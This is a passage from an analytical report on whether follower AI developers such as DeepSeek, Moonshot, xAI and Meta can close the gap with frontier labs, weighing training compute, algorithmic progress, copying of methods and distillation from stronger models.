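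A fairer comparison is between the training compute of finished models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and added little compute afterward. DeepSeek therefore used perhaps a tenth as much. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and general algorithmic progress of 2.8-fold to sixfold a year would explain a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 over that time. The remaining factor of 3.5 to 5.5 must come from DeepSeek's own methods, help from other companies' models, or error in the o1 estimate.

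Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek's V3 and did much worse on benchmarks, because it lacked design improvements that DeepSeek had worked out during 2024. Even so, Epoch AI judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leaders in compute efficiency.

DeepSeek's timing also helped. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and Epoch AI estimates that its main phase in R1 took less than a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3. thezvi points out that a follower could still do this training with little compute because nobody had scaled it up very far, and expects DeepSeek's shortage of compute to hurt it more as developers scale it up.

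DeepSeek doesn't seem to have come any closer since. CAISI placed V4 Pro, from April 2026, eight months behind. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 44 on its main index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A new version reached 53 in August, only one point ahead of an Alibaba model with about a sixtieth as many parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips (*KIMI之殇*, 2026, on the Chinese business news site Huxiu). That is almost 80 times the number that trained V3.

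### Moonshot

Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, and Moonshot said it turned compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Nvidia GB300 chips, which US export rules restrict, and of training K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5. The accusation about chips is the only public hint about the compute behind K3.

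Huxiu's *Kimi K3爆火，GPU先扛不住了* (2026) reports that K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, but Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, scored 56. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks," according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot itself said in its announcement that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

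In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) applied the same method to two indices and got very different lags.

| Basis for the estimate | K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Fedasiuk's report | "A matter of weeks" |
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest US models (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines (scaling01) | 2.9 months |
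| ECI, nearest US models (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines (scaling01) | 6.1 months |
| Overall judgment (thezvi) | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

The indices give different results because they test different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. The ECI covers a wider range and gives more credit for hard questions. On FrontierMath, K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot listed, but the list had no cybersecurity tests and very little mathematics. Moonshot also ran every test at K3's maximum effort setting.

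The estimates of a four-to-six-month lag are more convincing because they cover a broader set of skills, but they have weaknesses too. scaling01 computed K3's ECI score of 155.5 from a handful of early results, some from Moonshot itself, and the 90 percent interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2. A score at the top of that interval would shorten the lag considerably. thezvi had little chance to use the model and acknowledges larger error bars than usual.

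The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, a part of the joint UK and US cyber test with 41 tasks in which a model attacks flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading US models and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. The leading models gained full control on an average of 20 tasks, while K3 gained it on none. K3 did finish the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest US models finished it six or seven times.

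These results are weak evidence of K3's general ability. UK AISI and CAISI describe them as preliminary and base K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions of the US models from helping with attacks. The Decoder suggests that those safeguards may explain part of the gap, because if Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, few of them would have covered advanced hacking. In that case, K3 is weakest where Moonshot had little to copy, and its general scores overstate how well Moonshot would do without a leader to follow.

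Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on July 19, three days after Kimi K3's launch, because demand was close to its computing capacity. In October it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, close to Claude Opus 5.5's score. Moonshot cut the price for software developers by about a third, but subscribers complained of tighter limits. One developer calculated that the old monthly plan had allowed almost twice as much use as the new one. Huxiu attributes the tighter limits to a shortage of chips, which Moonshot has to divide between research and paying users.

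### xAI

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is now part of SpaceX and goes by the name SpaceXAI. It built its data centers very quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, both in Memphis, Tennessee, together held about 550,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

xAI used much of that capacity for single, enormous training runs. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5, going by Epoch AI's speculative estimates for both. Yet its ECI score only matched that of o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, and GPT-5 passed it a month later. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

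In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what the two sites held at the end of 2025. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025, though Epoch AI suspects the price includes a large premium. Anthropic's annualized revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, so it had customers waiting for that capacity. The chips were apparently worth more to xAI rented out than used to train or run Grok.

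xAI hasn't dropped out, however. It planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than it gave up. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, which it trained together with Cursor, a maker of coding tools that it had bought, according to TechNews' *SpaceXAI 發表 Grok 4.5 新模型，token 效率達同級模型二倍* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August. By early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked xAI fourth among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

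### Meta

At the end of 2025, Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or about a tenth of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI rented about 1.7 million. But Meta used much of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on its platforms. Outside estimates put the share used for frontier AI at about half in mid-2025, so Meta's AI researchers probably had less compute than OpenAI's.

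In 2024, Meta's Llama models were among the best open-weight models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users, and Meta reportedly discussed abandoning its largest version, Behemoth, in favor of a closed model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then reorganized the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang and recruited researchers from rivals with very large pay packages.

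The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Its ECI score was four points behind GPT-5.5 Pro's, a gap equal to a little over three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. By September, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among developers. Google, which owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute but had not yet released its Gemini 4 models, ranked below Z.ai.

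Meta followed in October with Muse Wonder, trained at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data center. By comparison, all the data centers OpenAI used at the end of 2025 together drew 1.9 gigawatts. Wang described the Muse Wonder series as "true frontier models," and on benchmarks Meta chose, they match or beat the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, cautioned that these results still had to hold up in independent testing. Meta also competes on price. It says Muse Ember, a small model from November, matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost.

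One of Meta's experiments suggests that its extra compute helped with unfamiliar tasks. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares the larger of the two Wonder models with a smaller model, Muse Spark 1.3, on tasks that Meta had targeted in the later stages of training and tasks that it hadn't. At the same score on the targeted tasks, the larger model did better on the others. Meta attributes this to the larger model's bigger and stronger pretrained base. If that holds for other developers, a follower that trains a modest base model heavily on popular skills will look closer to the frontier than it is.

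### Compute and standing compared

Anthropic is a fifth case, with a different outcome. Its cloud bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet in June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index, and its Opus 4.8 also scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap in research compute was probably smaller than the gap in bills, because OpenAI had many more users to serve.

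The lag formula gives a rough check on how well compute explains each developer's position. The table uses 14-fold annual growth in the leader's effective compute and assumes that all developers use compute equally well. It leaves out Moonshot for lack of an estimate.

| Developer and model | Compute compared | Leader's advantage | Predicted lag | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1 | Training compute for R1 and o1 | 10-fold | 10 months | 4 months |
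| xAI, Grok 4 | Training compute for Grok 4 and GPT-5 | 0.13-fold | 9 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| xAI, Grok 4 | All compute at xAI and OpenAI, end of 2025 | 2.6-fold | 4 months | 3 months |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Half of Meta's chips and all of OpenAI's, end of 2025 | 1.5-fold | 2 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Cloud spending in 2025 | 2.4-fold | 4 months | None (it led) |

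The compute used to train a single model is a poor guide to how well a developer does. Total compute is a much better guide for xAI and Meta, probably because developers use most of their compute for experiments, which is how they find efficient methods. xAI had the largest known training run but well under half of OpenAI's total compute. Its record therefore shows that a giant training run isn't enough, but it doesn't show that total compute matters little.

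These calculations are imprecise because the FLOP estimates for o1 and GPT-5 are speculative and Grok 4 came out months before the date of the totals. The assumption that Meta's researchers had half of the chips is also a guess. If they had only a third, the predicted lag would be almost four months.

Anthropic overcame a compute disadvantage of roughly two to one. DeepSeek, at a disadvantage of roughly ten to one, got within a few months of the frontier but didn't reach it. That fits Epoch AI's conclusion that better methods, copying and distillation probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The shortage seems to become too large for a developer to lead somewhere between those two ratios, but five data points are too few to determine where.

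R1 is good evidence that a follower with a small budget can reach a recent frontier ability within months. But it is poor evidence for the convergence that Gundlach and colleagues predict, because none of the four followers has a fixed budget. DeepSeek is trying to get far more chips, and Moonshot needed more of them as soon as K3 became popular.

Followers seem able to reach the leading group, which weakens the case for entrenchment. xAI matched a three-month-old OpenAI model about two years after its founding, and Meta recovered from a failure in little more than a year. But both had extremely rich backers, which most followers don't. The case for entrenchment looks stronger when it comes to customers. Anthropic's sales let it rent a rival's data center, while Moonshot had a popular model but had to turn new subscribers away. A few companies could end up with most of the revenue even if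 many can build good models.

DeepSeek and Moonshot best fit the third position, that capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead. Each came within months of the frontier, and then the leaders advanced further. In Pilz and colleagues' simple model, the largest spender also reaches each new ability first, but Anthropic's rise contradicts that. The leader can change even when the gap between leaders and followers stays the same.

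These four cases are a biased sample. DeepSeek and Moonshot are famous because they did better than other Chinese developers, and scaling01 makes the same criticism of studying only companies whose risky bets paid off. xAI and Meta are well known partly because they spent heavily and got little for it at first, so they may make compute look less useful than it is. One case can disprove a claim that something never happens, but measuring how often it happens would require following every company that was training large models in 2023, including Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, which dropped out of the frontier race in 2024.

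## How far cheaper hardware and better algorithms help followers

DeepSeek built R1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, partly because of general progress in algorithms. But OpenAI could use the same progress in its next model. If a leader has ten times a follower's compute and a new method doubles what each operation achieves, both can do what used to take twice their compute, and the leader still has a tenfold advantage.

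An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. In the Epoch AI essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho applies this test to every way a follower might catch up. Gains that both share shorten the lag, so the follower reaches last year's frontier sooner, but it doesn't reach this year's.

### Cheaper chips

Chip performance per dollar rose an average of 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. But according to Epoch AI, it rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales.

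Hardware progress hasn't reached all developers equally. Compared with an Nvidia H100 at its 2025 price, Nvidia's newer GB300 offers 2.3 times as much peak arithmetic performance per dollar, and Google's sixth-generation TPU offers 5.9 times as much. Google designs the TPU itself and pays little more than the cost of making it, while most other developers pay Nvidia's profit margin. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, offered only 0.3 times as much as the H100. On paper, a dollar bought Google about 18 times as much performance as it bought a Chinese company limited to the H20. The real difference was smaller, since these figures ignore memory speed and software.

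The data also stop at the end of 2025, and contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Memory now makes up 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components. Matsuoka therefore expects compute per dollar to improve by only 25 percent a year until 2030, or 10 percent if the memory shortage lasts. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging already limited chip production in 2025, which makes the forecast more plausible.

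Slower hardware progress would hurt both leaders and followers. If hardware improved by 10 percent a year instead of 49, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by about 12 months instead of about 10. A developer with a fixed budget depends more on hardware progress, and its effective compute would grow 3.1-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

Matsuoka also argues that expensive memory favors companies that bought chips earlier, because they have already written off the purchase price and pay only for power and upkeep. Matsuoka estimates that an owner of old H100s can run a model for less than a third of what it costs a newcomer buying GB300s in 2026. The estimated gap shrinks to about twofold in 2027, then grows again as the next generation of chips is paid off. This is a barrier to entry, but the owners of old chips aren't always the companies with the best models. For example,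 Anthropic is a leader but rents many of its chips from xAI, a follower.

### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analyzed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume the same annual rate for meek models.

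Later estimates vary widely, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that published rates differ by an order of magnitude. One reason is that they measure different things. The lowest rate below, from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, includes only what better algorithms add when the training data and model size stay the same. The highest, from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, concerns the cost of reaching a capability level that someone else has already reached.

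| What stays fixed | Source | Compute saved per year | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and model size | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| Performance, 2012 to 2023 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Score on the ECI | Epoch AI | About 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| A level that a leader has already reached | *Catch-up algorithmic progress* | Perhaps 60-fold | 7 months |

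Catch-up progress is the only kind in the table that favors followers by definition. Repeating a result is cheaper than getting it first, because the follower knows it is possible, can often read how it was done, and can train on a stronger model's answers. A leader at the frontier can't save money this way. The figure of 60 is very uncertain, though, and the saving disappears once the follower catches up.

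There is also some evidence that general progress is slower than these rates suggest. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones. The limit kept rising only in mathematics. If better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for every kind of task several-fold each year, newer models should have exceeded the old limits on most of the benchmarks.

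### Progress that pays more at larger scale

A single yearly rate also assumes that small and large developers gain equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed 7.9-fold, including the gain from switching to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

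Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the compute. If loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a, the new design's advantage grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the transformer's advantage over the LSTM as about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and get about 1,300-fold once they include Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance of parameters and training text. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would have delivered.

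Followers use transformers too, so the steeper curve doesn't change the ratio of compute between them and the leaders. It changes what the ratio is worth, because ten times the compute now removes a larger share of the remaining loss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with the formula

ability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Take a leader with T = 10 and a follower with T = 1. If A rises from 1 to 10, the leader's ability goes from 10 to 100, and the follower's stays at 1 because it lacks the compute to use the better methods.

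Large-scale methods are also harder for a small developer to discover. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. A developer that can run only small experiments may see a modest gain or none from such an improvement and drop the idea.

The extrapolation is long. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about 14,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, and their result is sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTM. Every developer now uses transformers or something close to them, so the gain from that switch is weak evidence about the gain from the next one. The newer changes in the study, from 2017 onward, gave about the same saving at every scale. The study didn't include reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since.

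### Compute and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separate the contributions of compute and methods for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fit the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder,

where y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures what one company consistently does better than others, its "secret sauce," and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to a single model.

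Ten times the compute raises the left side by 0.79, which takes a model from 50 percent to 69 percent. The same slope converts the other terms into compute. Between the first period (late 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), the period term rose by 0.69, which is worth as much as

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5 times the compute.

That would be a little over threefold a year on average, but the term was just as high in the middle period, so by this estimate all of the shared progress had happened by mid-2024.

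Mertens and colleagues then compare the best model of the first period with the best model of the last period. They also compare the first model to score above 15 percent with the smallest later model that did. The table shows how much each cause contributed to the change in log-odds, the left side of the equation, in each comparison.

| Cause | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15 percent: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
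|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the score rose from 30 to 85 percent while compute grew about 5,000-fold. Compute accounts for 77 percent of the earlier model's score and 88 percent of the later one's. Below the frontier, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Shared progress and companies' own methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. Better methods therefore help followers a great deal in matching existing abilities, but they have done much less to produce new ones.

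Developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, with Nvidia and Microsoft highest at about 60 times. DeepSeek's figure is only 2.3, which is surprising given its reputation. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate, so the data can't show whether the frontier companies have proprietary methods that make them more efficient. Luck and specialization also matter, since efficiency can differ 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same company.

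Some of the compute figures are uncertain. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, while Du lists 3.8 × 10^26, about a tenth as much. With Du's figure and the same slope, compute would add 2.1 to GPT-4.5's log-odds instead of 2.9, but that is still most of the increase. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that rely on such estimates and again found that compute was the dominant factor.

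The 50-fold saving in compute probably overstates what a newcomer could achieve. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model it had already trained, and the figure appears to cover only the training after the cut. A company starting from nothing would have to train the larger model first.

The study also relies mainly on one benchmark. On another, MATH Level 5, a set of hard math problems, shared progress was worth 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and compute's share of frontier progress fell from 75 to 73 percent. The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, frontier progress depended somewhat less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

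Their data lend some support to the idea that better algorithms help more at scale. Among major developers' larger models, the period term is equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute, while among their smaller models it is equivalent to less than a doubling. However, each group has only 61 models, and the gain for the smaller ones is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Cheaper use of old abilities

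Prices give the clearest evidence that old abilities are getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

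Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per run. A user with a fixed budget therefore benefits from falling prices but gets only part of the progress at the frontier.

Cheaper inference also helps developers, because much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts at problems. But leaders benefit too. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the capacity to run agents per unit of compute grew about 1.8-fold.

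Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 trailed the frontier by an average of 6 months on Artificial Analysis's index, 7 on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and 12 on LM Arena. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point below OpenAI's o1 score from the previous December. The 12-month lag may better reflect everyday experience, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

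Running these models is cheap, but companies such as Alibaba, Microsoft, Google and LG trained them on far more hardware than one gaming card.

### Inventing and copying ideas

A follower could still narrow the gap by inventing better methods than the leaders. Ho thinks this might work because companies short of compute have to look for savings, and their smaller training runs mean they lose less if a risky new method fails. DeepSeek found several important savings this way. Leaders may prefer to stick with recipes they know will work.

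Ho nonetheless thinks that leaders probably find new methods at least as fast as followers do. They have more compute for experiments and can pay more for researchers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Ho acknowledges that this record doesn't prove the inventions needed a lot of compute. Still, it gives little reason to expect followers to invent more than the leaders.

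Copying looks more promising, because leaders spend most of their research compute finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A follower that could copy everything and skip the experiments would need about a tenth of OpenAI's research budget to match its spending on final runs.

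Two Chinese followers that went public in January 2026 disclosed enough to estimate how much copying saves them. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. A tenfold gap in total research spending becomes a gap in final-run spending of about fourfold at MiniMax's share and eightfold at Z.ai's. The saving is real but far less than the tenfold saving that perfect copying would bring. MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40 percent of its final-run spending went to one video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to estimate. Without its video models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, about the same as Z.ai's.

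Copying can be fast when a follower knows what to aim for. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, with only an outline of how it worked. The copy, RoseTTAFold, scored 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and used about half the compute. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Ho has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

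A company that understood a new method immediately would still have to train a model with it, which Ho assumes takes three months. The shortest recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier are also three months.

Ideas also spread from followers to leaders. Researchers move from small companies and universities to the largest developers, and the largest developers read the papers that smaller ones publish. When a follower releases its weights and describes its methods, a leader with ten times the compute can use the same ideas. This is the weakest point in the argument that copying helps followers catch up. A follower may gain more from each idea it copies, but the leader can copy its ideas too. Ho expects copying to help followers only somewhat, and probably less than training on leaders' outputs does.

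### What would reverse the conclusion

A follower could overtake the leaders with a large enough discovery that it kept secret. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times the pretraining compute, so one discovery of that size could offset the whole gap. The discovery would have to work with little compute, and the follower would have to scale it up before the leaders copied it. OpenAI's lead in reasoning lasted only months. Followers that publish their methods would have even less time.

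Copying could also become more valuable if followers learned to skip more experiments. Their final training runs would then take up a growing share of their research compute, while the share for leaders' final runs stayed near 10 percent. There is some sign of this in MiniMax's filing but not in Z.ai's. Filings from more companies would make the answer clearer, since one estimate per company isn't enough to judge a trend.

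Slower growth in the leaders' compute might also change which algorithms researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that algorithmic progress may have favored large models because developers were scaling up and wanted methods that worked for them. If their compute grew more slowly, leaders would have more reason to look for methods that work with the compute they have. Smaller developers could then use more of what the leaders discovered, and any follower still adding compute faster than the leaders would close the remaining gap.

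## How far distillation closes the gap

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). New algorithms eventually reach leaders and followers alike, but only a follower can learn from a rival's stronger model. Judged by Ho's test of whether a gain helps followers more than leaders, distillation does better than any other way of catching up. Epoch AI calls it probably the most compelling explanation of how developers with little compute keep up.

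### How distillation works

The developer first collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. Its choice of prompts lets it target particular skills, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The developer then filters the answers. A program can check a calculation or run code against tests, and another model can grade answers that have no simple check.

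Next, the developer trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. The student has usually been pretrained already, so this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, needs far less text than pretraining. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems. The teacher can also help by writing problems or scoring the student's attempts.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

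Distillation is harder to trace in large developers' pipelines. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of a developer that uses a GPT model to create training data for a small model that only converts PDFs into clean text. The small model then produces a great deal of training text for another model, and it is hard to say how much that last model owes to GPT.

Distillation favors followers because it lets them benefit from a leader's research without repeating it, and research takes up most of a leader's compute. A follower that trains on the leader's answers gets much of the skill without knowing how the leader produced it, whereas a follower that only hears about a new method still has to work out the details.

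Distillation takes little data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, roughly 1/3,700 as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Even at an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, that would cost $5 million, a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

Leading developers also distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. This helps them compete on price, but it can't advance the frontier, because the teacher model is already there.

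### What the student gains

The clearest data come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models Alibaba had already pretrained. Epoch AI lists their scores on GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests: AIME, a difficult competition for high school students, and MATH, an easier set of competition problems. Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process any one token.

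| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student is within 10 points of its teacher, R1, on all three tests. The smallest gets 84 percent on MATH but makes six times as many mistakes as R1. On GPQA Diamond, it scores only 9 points above random guessing among four options.

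The estimated compute saving varies just as much. Epoch AI finds that distilled models match other models' GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute, and their MATH scores with a hundredth or less of the compute. A single benchmark is therefore a poor basis for judging distillation.

Evidence across many benchmarks is thin. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. But votes on everyday questions miss many differences between models, and the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

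Neither case measures compute savings directly, since one reduced the amount of training text and the other reduced the number of parameters. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower approach the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

By the lag formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is just over 10 months behind when the leader's compute grows 14-fold a year. If distillation made the follower's compute go three times as far, the lag would fall to 5.5 months, and at five times it would be about 3 months. Most measurements of the best open-weight models' lag are close to that range.

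The match doesn't prove that distillation is the cause, because good engineering or a poor estimate of OpenAI's compute could also explain all of the compute that DeepSeek appears to have saved beyond general algorithmic progress.

Distillation works better when the student model trains on the teacher's full reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. That 8.6-point difference is larger than the 7-point gap CAISI measured between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. But DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on CAISI's private coding test, so a gain of that size on SWE-bench Verified may close much less than the whole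 gap.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security tasks. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that student models trained on exact reasoning again did better than those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

### Where imitation stops

A student learns by reducing its average error in predicting the teacher's text, and that error has two parts:

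average loss = unpredictability of the teacher's text + mismatch between student and teacher

Training can't change the first part. The second is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly therefore matches it but doesn't surpass it.

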